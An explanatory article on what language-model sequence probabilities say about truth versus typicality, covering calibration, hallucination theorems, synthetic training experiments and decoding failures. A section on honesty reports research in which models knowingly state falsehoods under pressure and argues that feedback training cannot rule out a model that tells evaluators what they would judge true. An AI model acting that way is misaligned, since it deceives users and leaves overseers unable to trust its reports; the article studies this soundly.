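# Sequence Probability in Language Models: When It Tracks Truth and When It Tracks Typicality

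## What a sequence probability is, and what it might be evidence of

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole reply after that prompt, which is called its sequence probability. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this number for any text, true or false, whether or not the model wrote it. A high value might mean that the text is true, because training on a great deal of accurate writing leads a model to assign higher probabilities to accurate statements. It might also mean that the text is short, a stock phrase, or the kind of thing people often write.

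### From tokens to whole texts

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of entries. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of these probabilities for the tokens it contains. Suppose the prompt is "The train leaves" and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "at", then 0.1 to "noon", then 0.8 to a token that marks the end of the text. The continuation "at noon" has a sequence probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The product includes the end marker because the figure would otherwise also cover every longer continuation that begins with "at noon".

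Such products shrink quickly as a text gets longer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1. Practitioners therefore use the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For "at noon" the natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −0.22, which add up to −3.22. Values closer to zero mean more probable text. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a length-normalised score, here −1.07. The exponential of the negative of that score is the perplexity, here 2.9, which means that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens.

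What a language model's probabilities represent depends on how it was trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training raises the log-probability of that text, which pushes the model's probabilities towards the relative frequencies of the language the text came from. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may well continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. If a model matched the language perfectly, high probability would mean "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's words.

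Developers then usually train the base model further, on instructions with good responses, on human preferences, or on tasks with checkable results. This produces the post-trained model that answers the quiz question. Where this training uses a reward, the ideal result makes the new probability of a reply proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training penalises drift from the starting model. If two replies start out equally probable and their rewards differ by one point, then with β at 0.5 the higher-reward reply becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. That shift is information about correctness if the extra point came from passing an arithmetic check, but not if raters gave it for a friendlier tone.

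### Ranking answers and stating odds

A score can be informative about correctness in two ways that are easily confused. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

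A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. A model can be calibrated without its probabilities separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If half its answers are right and it gives every answer 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. If it gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities can't be used as odds because none of the answers given 0.98 are right.

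Calibration is also relative to the event being predicted. Next-token training rewards a model for accurate next-token probabilities, but Aboulalaâ stresses that this "entails nothing" about the accuracy of its probabilities that statements are true. If 70% of the sentences in a corpus beginning "The capital of Australia is" went on to name Sydney, a model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 there would be perfectly calibrated on tokens but would put most of its probability on a false answer. According to Aboulalaâ, post-training weakens even token-level calibration, because rewards concentrate probability on preferred replies without a matching gain in accuracy.

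### The answer and its wording

A model that represents the facts accurately can still give its highest probability to a false text, because a text's probability depends on more than the claim it makes. Suppose a model has four possible replies to the question about Australia's capital.

| Reply | Answer it gives | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | Sydney | 0.40 |
| "Canberra" | Canberra | 0.25 |
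| "It's Canberra" | Canberra | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | Canberra | 0.15 |

The most probable answer is Canberra, which is correct and has a total probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60 across its three wordings, but the most probable single text is "Sydney", at 0.40. The probability of a text is the probability of its answer times the probability of that wording given the answer, which is 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.25 for the bare word "Canberra" and 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for "Sydney". In natural logarithms, Canberra leads by 0.41 as an answer, but the bare word loses 0.88 because Canberra's probability is split among three wordings.

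Wording distorts the ranking only when the candidates differ in how their probability is spread across phrasings. If "Sydney" had also had three phrasings in the same proportions, its most likely phrasing would have had a probability of 0.17, and the ranking of texts would have matched the ranking of answers. Long texts leave far more room for such differences. If an explanation has twenty sentences, each with ten equally likely phrasings, wording alone contributes −46 to the log-probability of any one version, while a nine-to-one preference between two answers makes a difference of 2.2. A slight difference in how freely two explanations can vary their phrasing is then enough to outweigh the model's preference between the answers.

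The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, which gives its semantic confidence. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) defines this sum formally, using a function that maps each string to the event it describes. According to the paper, this function is hard to build because it is unclear which event a reply such as "probably heads" describes, and a realistic reply may describe many events at once. Adding up wordings also gives the model no new knowledge, so if it had put a total of 0.60 on Sydney, Sydney would still have had the highest sum.

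### A hundred flips of a biased coin

In language models and in simpler random processes, the most probable sequence can be much less probable than a group of sequences that are each less probable than it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence, the mode, is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, about 6.5 × 10^−23, so in practice nobody will ever see it. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less probable, at 5.9 × 10^−30. But there are about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%, as *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes for the same coin.

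Each flip has an average log-probability of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673, and the negative of that average, 0.673, is the entropy of the flip. In information theory, the typical set consists of the sequences whose log-probability per flip is within a chosen tolerance of −0.673. With a tolerance of 0.041, these are exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. For any positive tolerance, the typical set holds nearly all the probability once the number of flips is large enough. The all-heads sequence has a log-probability of −0.511 per flip, which is too high to be in the set with a tolerance of 0.041, no matter how many flips there are.

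In everyday use, "typical" can mean easy to guess, and all heads is the easiest sequence to guess, yet it is atypical in the technical sense just defined. Something similar may hold for a bland, repetitive paragraph. However, the theory applies to text only by analogy. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) use the same coin example in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, but caution that the formal result assumes a source with stable long-run statistics. Standard language models lack these, partly because their texts end.

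Nothing is wrong with the all-heads sequence, as *Making the Most of your Model* also observes, because a coin has no task. Problems arise when someone assumes that the most probable string represents the group of strings they care about, such as those with the usual number of heads or those that name the capital of Australia.

### Three readings of one number

Even if the wording problem were solved and each answer had a single probability, that number could still mean how often people write such an answer, how likely the model is to give it, or how likely it is to be true. Wagner and Abend call these the completion, response and event distributions, and argue that much published work shifts between them. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time again shows the difference.

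If sequence probability measures what people write, the probability of "heads" should match the share of texts about coin tosses in which heads comes up. That share depends on writers' habits as much as on how coins land. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

If a model has to predict one toss and is scored on accuracy, its best policy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Saying "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. So the ideal probability of the model saying "heads" is 1, even though the probability that the coin lands heads is 0.6.

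Real models show this gap. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", each in a plain version and in one that asked for a fair or random choice. They drew five replies per version and recorded the token probabilities. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of 0.998 or more even when the prompt specified a fair coin. Both always rolled a 4, and GPT-4.1 gave that roll a probability above 0.9, compared with 0.17 for a fair die. Yet both could state the correct odds in follow-up conversations. Five replies per prompt is a small sample, but the token probabilities are so far from the true odds that more replies would hardly change the result. These probabilities reflect what the models tend to say and are a very poor guide to the odds of a coin.

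The share of people who believe a claim can also differ from the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that answered in proportion to the population would confidently assert that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. A model with access to the scientific evidence has no reason to assign the claim a probability anywhere near 10%.

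Many studies find that the probability a post-trained model assigns to its answer is higher than the rate at which such answers are right, and they call this overconfidence a failure of calibration. In their most contentious conclusion, Wagner and Abend call this diagnosis a category error. A model that aims at accuracy should always give its best guess when asked for someone's date of birth, however shaky the guess, so the probability of the reply isn't supposed to equal the chance that it is right. They would have the model state its odds in the reply, though they concede that stated odds are often poorly calibrated too.

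The argument is persuasive about calibration but much less decisive about discrimination, because a number can fail as a probability of truth and still rank true answers above false ones. The ranking survives if training stops short of the ideal and the model spreads its probability more thinly across answers to questions it knows less about. At the ideal, every best guess would have a probability of 1, so probability could not be used to rank them. We need experiments to find out how close actual models come to that ideal.

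### Correctness, honesty and the missing answer key

An answer is correct if it is true, and a model is honest if it says what it holds to be true. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or know the facts and give a false answer on purpose. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and honesty separately. They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give it a reason to state something else, such as by asking it to draft a press statement. Comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed, but the test requires only that a model's answers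 stay the same when it has no such reason to change them.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines honesty differently, as making claims only as strongly as the evidence allows, which is close to calibration. Under either definition, sequence probability is an awkward measure of honesty. It is the probability of a statement given its prompt, so a model that reliably lies in some situation assigns the lie a high probability there.

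Anyone supervising a model would still like its sequence probabilities to indicate which answers are right. The other ways to reward right answers in training, or catch wrong ones in use, require someone to label the answers as right or wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes that such labels are often difficult or expensive to obtain for training on reasoning tasks. For some questions, nobody has them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about rain, but they have no record of sunshine, so they cannot reward a right answer about it, even if the model could work one out from the other measurements.

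Good behaviour on checkable questions does not show that a model is honest. A model that reports its own best guess and a model that reports whatever its evaluators would judge to be true can give the same answers, and so receive the same rewards, wherever the evaluators judge correctly. Their answers differ only where the evaluators would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues use this to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Their theorem is about training by feedback, so it leaves open whether some quantity measured from the model could help an overseer tell the two kinds of model apart.

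Sequence probability is an obvious candidate for a signal of correctness, since it takes almost no compute and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Developers already use it and related measures in place of an answer key. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training models on reasoning tasks, can use sequence probability as one of the rewards for a model's own replies. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), methods of this kind depend on the assumption that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Where that assumption fails, rewarding confidence trains the model to repeat its mistakes with higher confidence.

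## Proofs and synthetic data: what learning to predict text guarantees about truth

Base models learn from largely accurate text, which is the main reason to expect their more probable statements to be true more often. Researchers have examined this reasoning with proofs and with small training experiments in which they control which statements are true and how often each one appears. The reasoning can hold for facts that the text repeats or that follow from a rule, but it fails for isolated facts, such as a private person's birthday, even if the training text contains no errors.

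### A model's probability as a test of validity

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects producing statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. It proves that if a base model's probabilities are a poor guide to validity, the model must also produce falsehoods, provided it matches its training text in one respect.

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible statements, split into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a statement the model generates is false.

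For the judging task, imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones sampled from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge by comparing its probability for each statement with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. A statement above this threshold counts as valid, and any other counts as an error. The judge's share of mistakes is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is:

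err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that consists of statements above the threshold and the same share of the model's own output. If these shares are 80% and 90%, δ is 0.1.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. First, the judge can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, the judge can reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the test, and the model puts at least b − δ of its probability at or below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors, and adding the two cases gives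 the theorem.

Birthdays show how the terms behave. Suppose a body of text states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. A model has learned 800 of them but has never seen the other 200 and can't work them out. If it matches the text as well as it can, it gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 200 × 365 = 73,000 possible statements about the others, so each gets 1/365,000.

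| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements | 1,000 | One right date per person |
| Errors | 364,000 | 364 wrong dates per person |
| err_iiv | 0.1 | The judge rejects 200 true statements, a tenth of the test |
| Valid statements divided by errors | 0.003 | 1/364 |
| δ | 0 | 80% of the text and 80% of the output exceed the threshold |
| Lower bound on err | 0.197 | 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0 |
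| Actual err | 0.199 | 0.2 × 364/365 |

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and the training objective gives a reason to expect that. Training lowers the prediction loss, which is the average of −ln p̂ over the text. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, changes the loss by −p(A)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)). At s = 1, the slope of this change is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum.

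A δ of zero is still a weak form of calibration. It applies at only one threshold, and a model that gave every statement the same probability would satisfy it. Like next-token calibration, it measures how well the model matches the distribution of text, not whether its statements are true.

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If the model in the example repeated only the 800 birthdays it knew, it would never be wrong. All its output would exceed the threshold, compared with 80% of the text, so δ would be 0.2 and the lower bound would vanish. But the model would predict new text from the same source badly, because it would give zero probability to true statements about the other 200 people, making its loss on those statements infinite.

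The theorem also supports using sequence probability as a signal of truth. Rearranged, it gives err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2, so a calibrated model that rarely generates falsehoods must have probabilities that separate valid statements from errors fairly well. But the errors in the test are drawn uniformly at random, and most of those are easy to reject. If each person had one wrong date that many people believed, those dates would make up only 1 in 364 of the errors in the test, and a judge could accept all of them with little loss of accuracy.

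### Facts that appear once

Nobody has a list of the facts missing from a real training corpus, so Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use an estimate due to Alan Turing. It takes the share of examples that appear exactly once as the chance that the next example will be new. Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two private people. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about people mentioned only once, so the next birthday statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new.

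The estimate works because a fact that makes up a share q of the text appears exactly once in N examples with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives its average contribution to the share of once-seen examples, q(1 − q)^(N−1). The chance that the fact is absent from all N examples and then comes up next is q(1 − q)^N, which is almost the same if q is small. Summed over all facts, the once-seen share is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next example contains a fact the model has never seen.

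Kalai and colleagues derive the link to falsehoods from their theorem. For a person missing from the data, the right date has no connection to anything the model learned, so the proof can treat it as drawn uniformly at random after training. Suppose the judge accepts k of the 365 dates. It rejects the right one with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates carry equal weight in the test, so the expected error rate is half the sum of these two numbers, which is 1/2 for any k. If unseen people account for 20% of the text, they add about 0.1 to err_iiv, and the factor of 2 in the theorem brings this back to 20%.

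So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. More exactly, with 99% probability, err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, where sr is the once-seen share. The second term has a 2 on top because "I don't know" now counts as a valid reply alongside the right date. With sr at 0.2 and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a corpus of a million examples and at least 18% for 100 million. The true minimum can't be much above 20%, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is almost exactly the once-seen share when N is large. It memorises every birthday it sees and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else.

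### When the assumptions fail

Both proofs assume training text without errors. Real corpora contain many, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates because base models also reproduce mistakes from their training text. Such errors are a more serious problem for sequence probability than missing birthdays are. A model spreads probability across many dates when a birthday is unknown, but it can give a widely repeated misconception more probability than the truth.

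The bound for once-seen facts also assumes that no pattern connects the facts. If the model can learn a pattern, err_iiv can fall close to zero and the model need not make errors. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for base models to get arithmetic wrong. Repetition helps in the same way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which all appear many times in training text and which models rarely get wrong.

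Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in several places online. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Their bound is a minimum for one source of error, so a model without that source can still be unreliable.

A model may also be unable to represent a pattern that is plain in the data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". The trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives "her mind" the same probability each time and must be wrong at least half the time on average. Fixing this takes a better model rather than more training text. Similarly, when asked ten times to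 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers of 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The main bound also depends on the number of wrong alternatives. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound becomes vacuous. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which covers the trigram example. One version of the bound in the earlier paper has an error term that grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up on the theory, points out that this version becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

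Post-training is the main reason δ might be large. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but afterwards the match was much worse. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular claim that falsehoods are inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no errors but is badly calibrated in their sense. A large δ makes an error-free model possible but does not guarantee one. If the model in the birthday example named 1 January for each of the 200 people it had never seen, δ would be about 0.2 and almost a fifth of its statements would still be false.

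### Training models on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training models on data whose repetition they controlled. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each film fact in the data had a fixed format: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model was trained on 10,000 facts sampled with replacement and then generated 10,000 of its own. Miao and Kearns varied the once-seen share from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. As the share increased, the rate of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

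The direction is as predicted, but the final figure is half the once-seen share. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the once-seen share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of effects. Bigram models are also a poor fit for the task. They predict the director from the film alone and the genre from the director alone, so they easily combine two true facts into a false one. Models that used more of the preceding text made fewer errors on the same kind of data, so the slope partly reflects the weakness of the bigram model.

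In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns used two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models. They trained the models further on 10,000 synthetic biographies that gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. The once-seen share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and a lower share was again associated with fewer falsehoods. They then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the data. In the small T5 model, with a once-seen share of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The rate of false statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began, while it kept improving slowly in the model trained without repetition.

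The same treatment had the opposite effect on GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased its falsehoods, while repeating them early reduced them by 8–10%. In T5, early repetition made no difference to the final rate. The bound allows all of these outcomes, because miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but need not lower the actual rate. Where repetition reduced falsehoods, Miao and Kearns think the models shifted probability towards facts they had learned with high confidence and so generated fewer doubtful ones. They warn that such a model may be biased towards the repeated facts. If their explanation is right, the model becomes more accurate by generating familiar facts more often, without having learned any new ones.

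### When inferring truth improves prediction

Distinguishing true text from false can also help a model predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation. A model that classifies the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

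They built a synthetic world to isolate this effect. Every training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. If ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99 every time. A model that checks the first pair can give it a probability of nearly 1 after a true pair and 1/512 after a false one. With very many attributes, checking the first pair reduces prediction loss by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. That is 1 bit per example at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

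Even this small saving was enough for a model to learn to separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the simplest version of the neural network behind current language models, with ρ at 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. After about 7,500 batches, a simple linear classifier could suddenly detect from the model's internal activations whether the first pair was true. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair. The effect appeared later at ρ = 0.999 and did not appear when all the training examples were true.

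Their analysis of a simplified model explains how the check works. The model combines the attribute it has memorised for the first subject with the one given in the text. If the two match, parts of the combined vector cancel and leave a shorter one. The next step in the network rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges what remains of a short vector, including the prediction for the second subject. The model therefore predicts more confidently after a true pair than after a false one.

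The model learns a truth signal here in a limited sense, since "true" means the attribute that the training data most often pairs with a subject. After a false statement, the model uses this signal to make the truth less probable, because doing so predicts the text better. High sequence probability then means that a statement matches the reliability of the text before it.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether falsehoods cluster like this in real text, using 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because an event is labelled false if the article presents it as not having happened. In an accurate report that a strike was called off, the strike would count as a false event.

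The evidence from trained models is stronger. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two stages. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta trained on ordinary text. In sentences about which language a person speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. A linear classifier could separate true from false sentences in the model's activations with over 95% accuracy, and shifting the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences. This suggests that the model's internal representation of truth affects its predictions, so the drop in probability may not be just imitation of a run of wrong answers.

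The simple mechanism only partly carries over to Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. Across its training snapshots, memorisation and the truth signal grew together for much of training. From step 10,000 to the end, the share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 55% to 88%, and the truth classifier's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.83. But the signal built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that the rescaling step produced it.

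### When the errors follow a rule

In that synthetic world, correct attributes were far more common than any particular wrong one. Krestnikov (2026) removed this advantage in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all possible wrong ones combined.

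When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. The smaller models did not favor it, partly because they gave probability to strings that never occurred in training. When the errors all came from one false rule, the largest model gave the correct solution 48.8%, just under half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. A consistent falsehood therefore did as well as the truth when the two were equally common. When there were four false solutions for every correct one, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of pairs.

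A more common measure would have made this preference look larger than it was. When Krestnikov used average log-probability per token to compare the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the training data, the correct one scored higher 87.4% of the time. Random errors can take a dozen forms on average, and a model that can't predict which one will appear spreads its probability over all of them. The correct solution wins such comparisons for the same reason that "Sydney" beat "Canberra" as a single text.

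Further tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters varied how predictable each problem's error was. The correct solution's share was 55–57% with random errors, about 50% with a single false rule, and 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared. The last figure might reflect lower confidence in the correct solution more than a shift to the false one, since the correct solution still scored higher than the particular error in the training data. In one exception, a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication left the correct solution with 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew that explanation after two experiments designed to test it turned out to measure something else.

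A base model's probability can therefore separate true from false when the training text settles the question, either by repeating the answer or by following a rule the model can learn, and when errors are rarer or less regular than the truth. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, no probability computed from that text can identify the right date, but the model's probabilities may still show that its answer is a guess. The calibrated model in the earlier example would put nearly all its probability on one date for each of the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned, and 1/365 on each date for the other 200. That difference would disappear if post-training taught the model to answer "1 January" confidently whenever it hadn't learned the date.

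## Search experiments: what the most probable text looks like

Researchers have searched for a model's mode, the single most probable text for a prompt, in translation, story writing and answers to instructions. The mode was often worthless, and in many cases it contained no words. More probable text is therefore not always better.

### Beam search and the empty translation

A search for the most probable text can't check every possible text because there are far too many. The simplest shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the most probable text, because a slightly less probable first word may lead to a much more probable sentence. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam of 10, it extends each of the ten by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the ten most probable results and repeats. A text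 that has reached its end marker is no longer extended but is still ranked with the others, and the search stops when a finished text is the most probable of the ten.

By the late 2010s, translation researchers knew that widening the beam beyond a certain point made translations shorter and worse, even though a wider beam misses fewer probable texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the cause by computing the true mode, the model's most probable translation. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so once they had one complete translation, they could discard any less probable partial translation and all its continuations. This made exact search feasible for all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set.

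For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was an end marker with nothing before it. The table shows one model's results, with quality measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

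Beam search gave usable translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, and gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.6. The good translation has a probability of 0.6^20, or 0.000037, so the empty one is 27 times as probable. But if 39 other tokens are more probable than the end marker at the first position, a beam of 10 drops the empty translation at the first step, when the start of the good one is still more probable. A beam of 100 keeps the empty translation and eventually selects it. Wide beams favor translations that break off early for the same reason.

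Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, report an example from a Chinese–English translation model. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model assigned the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. It assigned "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000.

The problem occurred in several types of network. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable output was empty for 47.7% of sentences in an older recurrent model, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger, highly tuned transformer. In their main model, it was empty for almost every input sentence of more than 40 tokens.

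### Loops in longer texts

When a model continues a story or an article, searching for probable text often produces repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By that measure, 73.66% of passages were repetitive with greedy decoding and 28.94% with a beam of 16, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages. When they sampled tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the rate was 0.22%, but much of that text was incoherent.

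Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, also found frequent repetition in a model they had trained on Wikipedia. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

The model assigned the looping text a much higher probability per token than human writing. Greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human ones. Yet a loop is unlikely to be the most probable text. A 200-token passage with a perplexity of 1.5 has a log-probability of about −81, so stopping immediately would be more probable even if its probability were only 1 in 10^35. When GPT-2 was given an opening about English-speaking unicorns, beam search with a width of 64 or more ended the text immediately.

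Repetition also became less common as beams widened, which Holtzman and colleagues attributed largely to shorter output. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, found the same decline in German–English translation models that received only part of the source sentence. Loops come from choosing probable tokens one step at a time, while a more thorough search tends to find a very short or empty text.

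### Errors in the model

One explanation is that the model's probabilities are wrong in these regions, and for loops the evidence is good. Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability of a phrase as they repeated it and found that each repetition made the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Greedy decoding cannot get out of such a loop, because the next repetition is always the most probable continuation. Ordinary training does little to correct this, since human writing contains few long loops.

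Holtzman and colleagues suspected a deeper cause, which is that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps moving to less predictable words. They doubted that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would capture this. Welleck and colleagues tested a different training objective, adding a penalty that grows with the probability a model gives to tokens that would repeat earlier text. With a beam of 10, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, while perplexity on human text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations in 82% of comparisons.

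Two models can therefore predict human writing almost equally well and still differ greatly in the text they make most probable. This suggests that loops are avoidable in a model trained on one word at a time. But the penalty targeted repetition directly, so we can infer little from its success about other faults in highly probable text.

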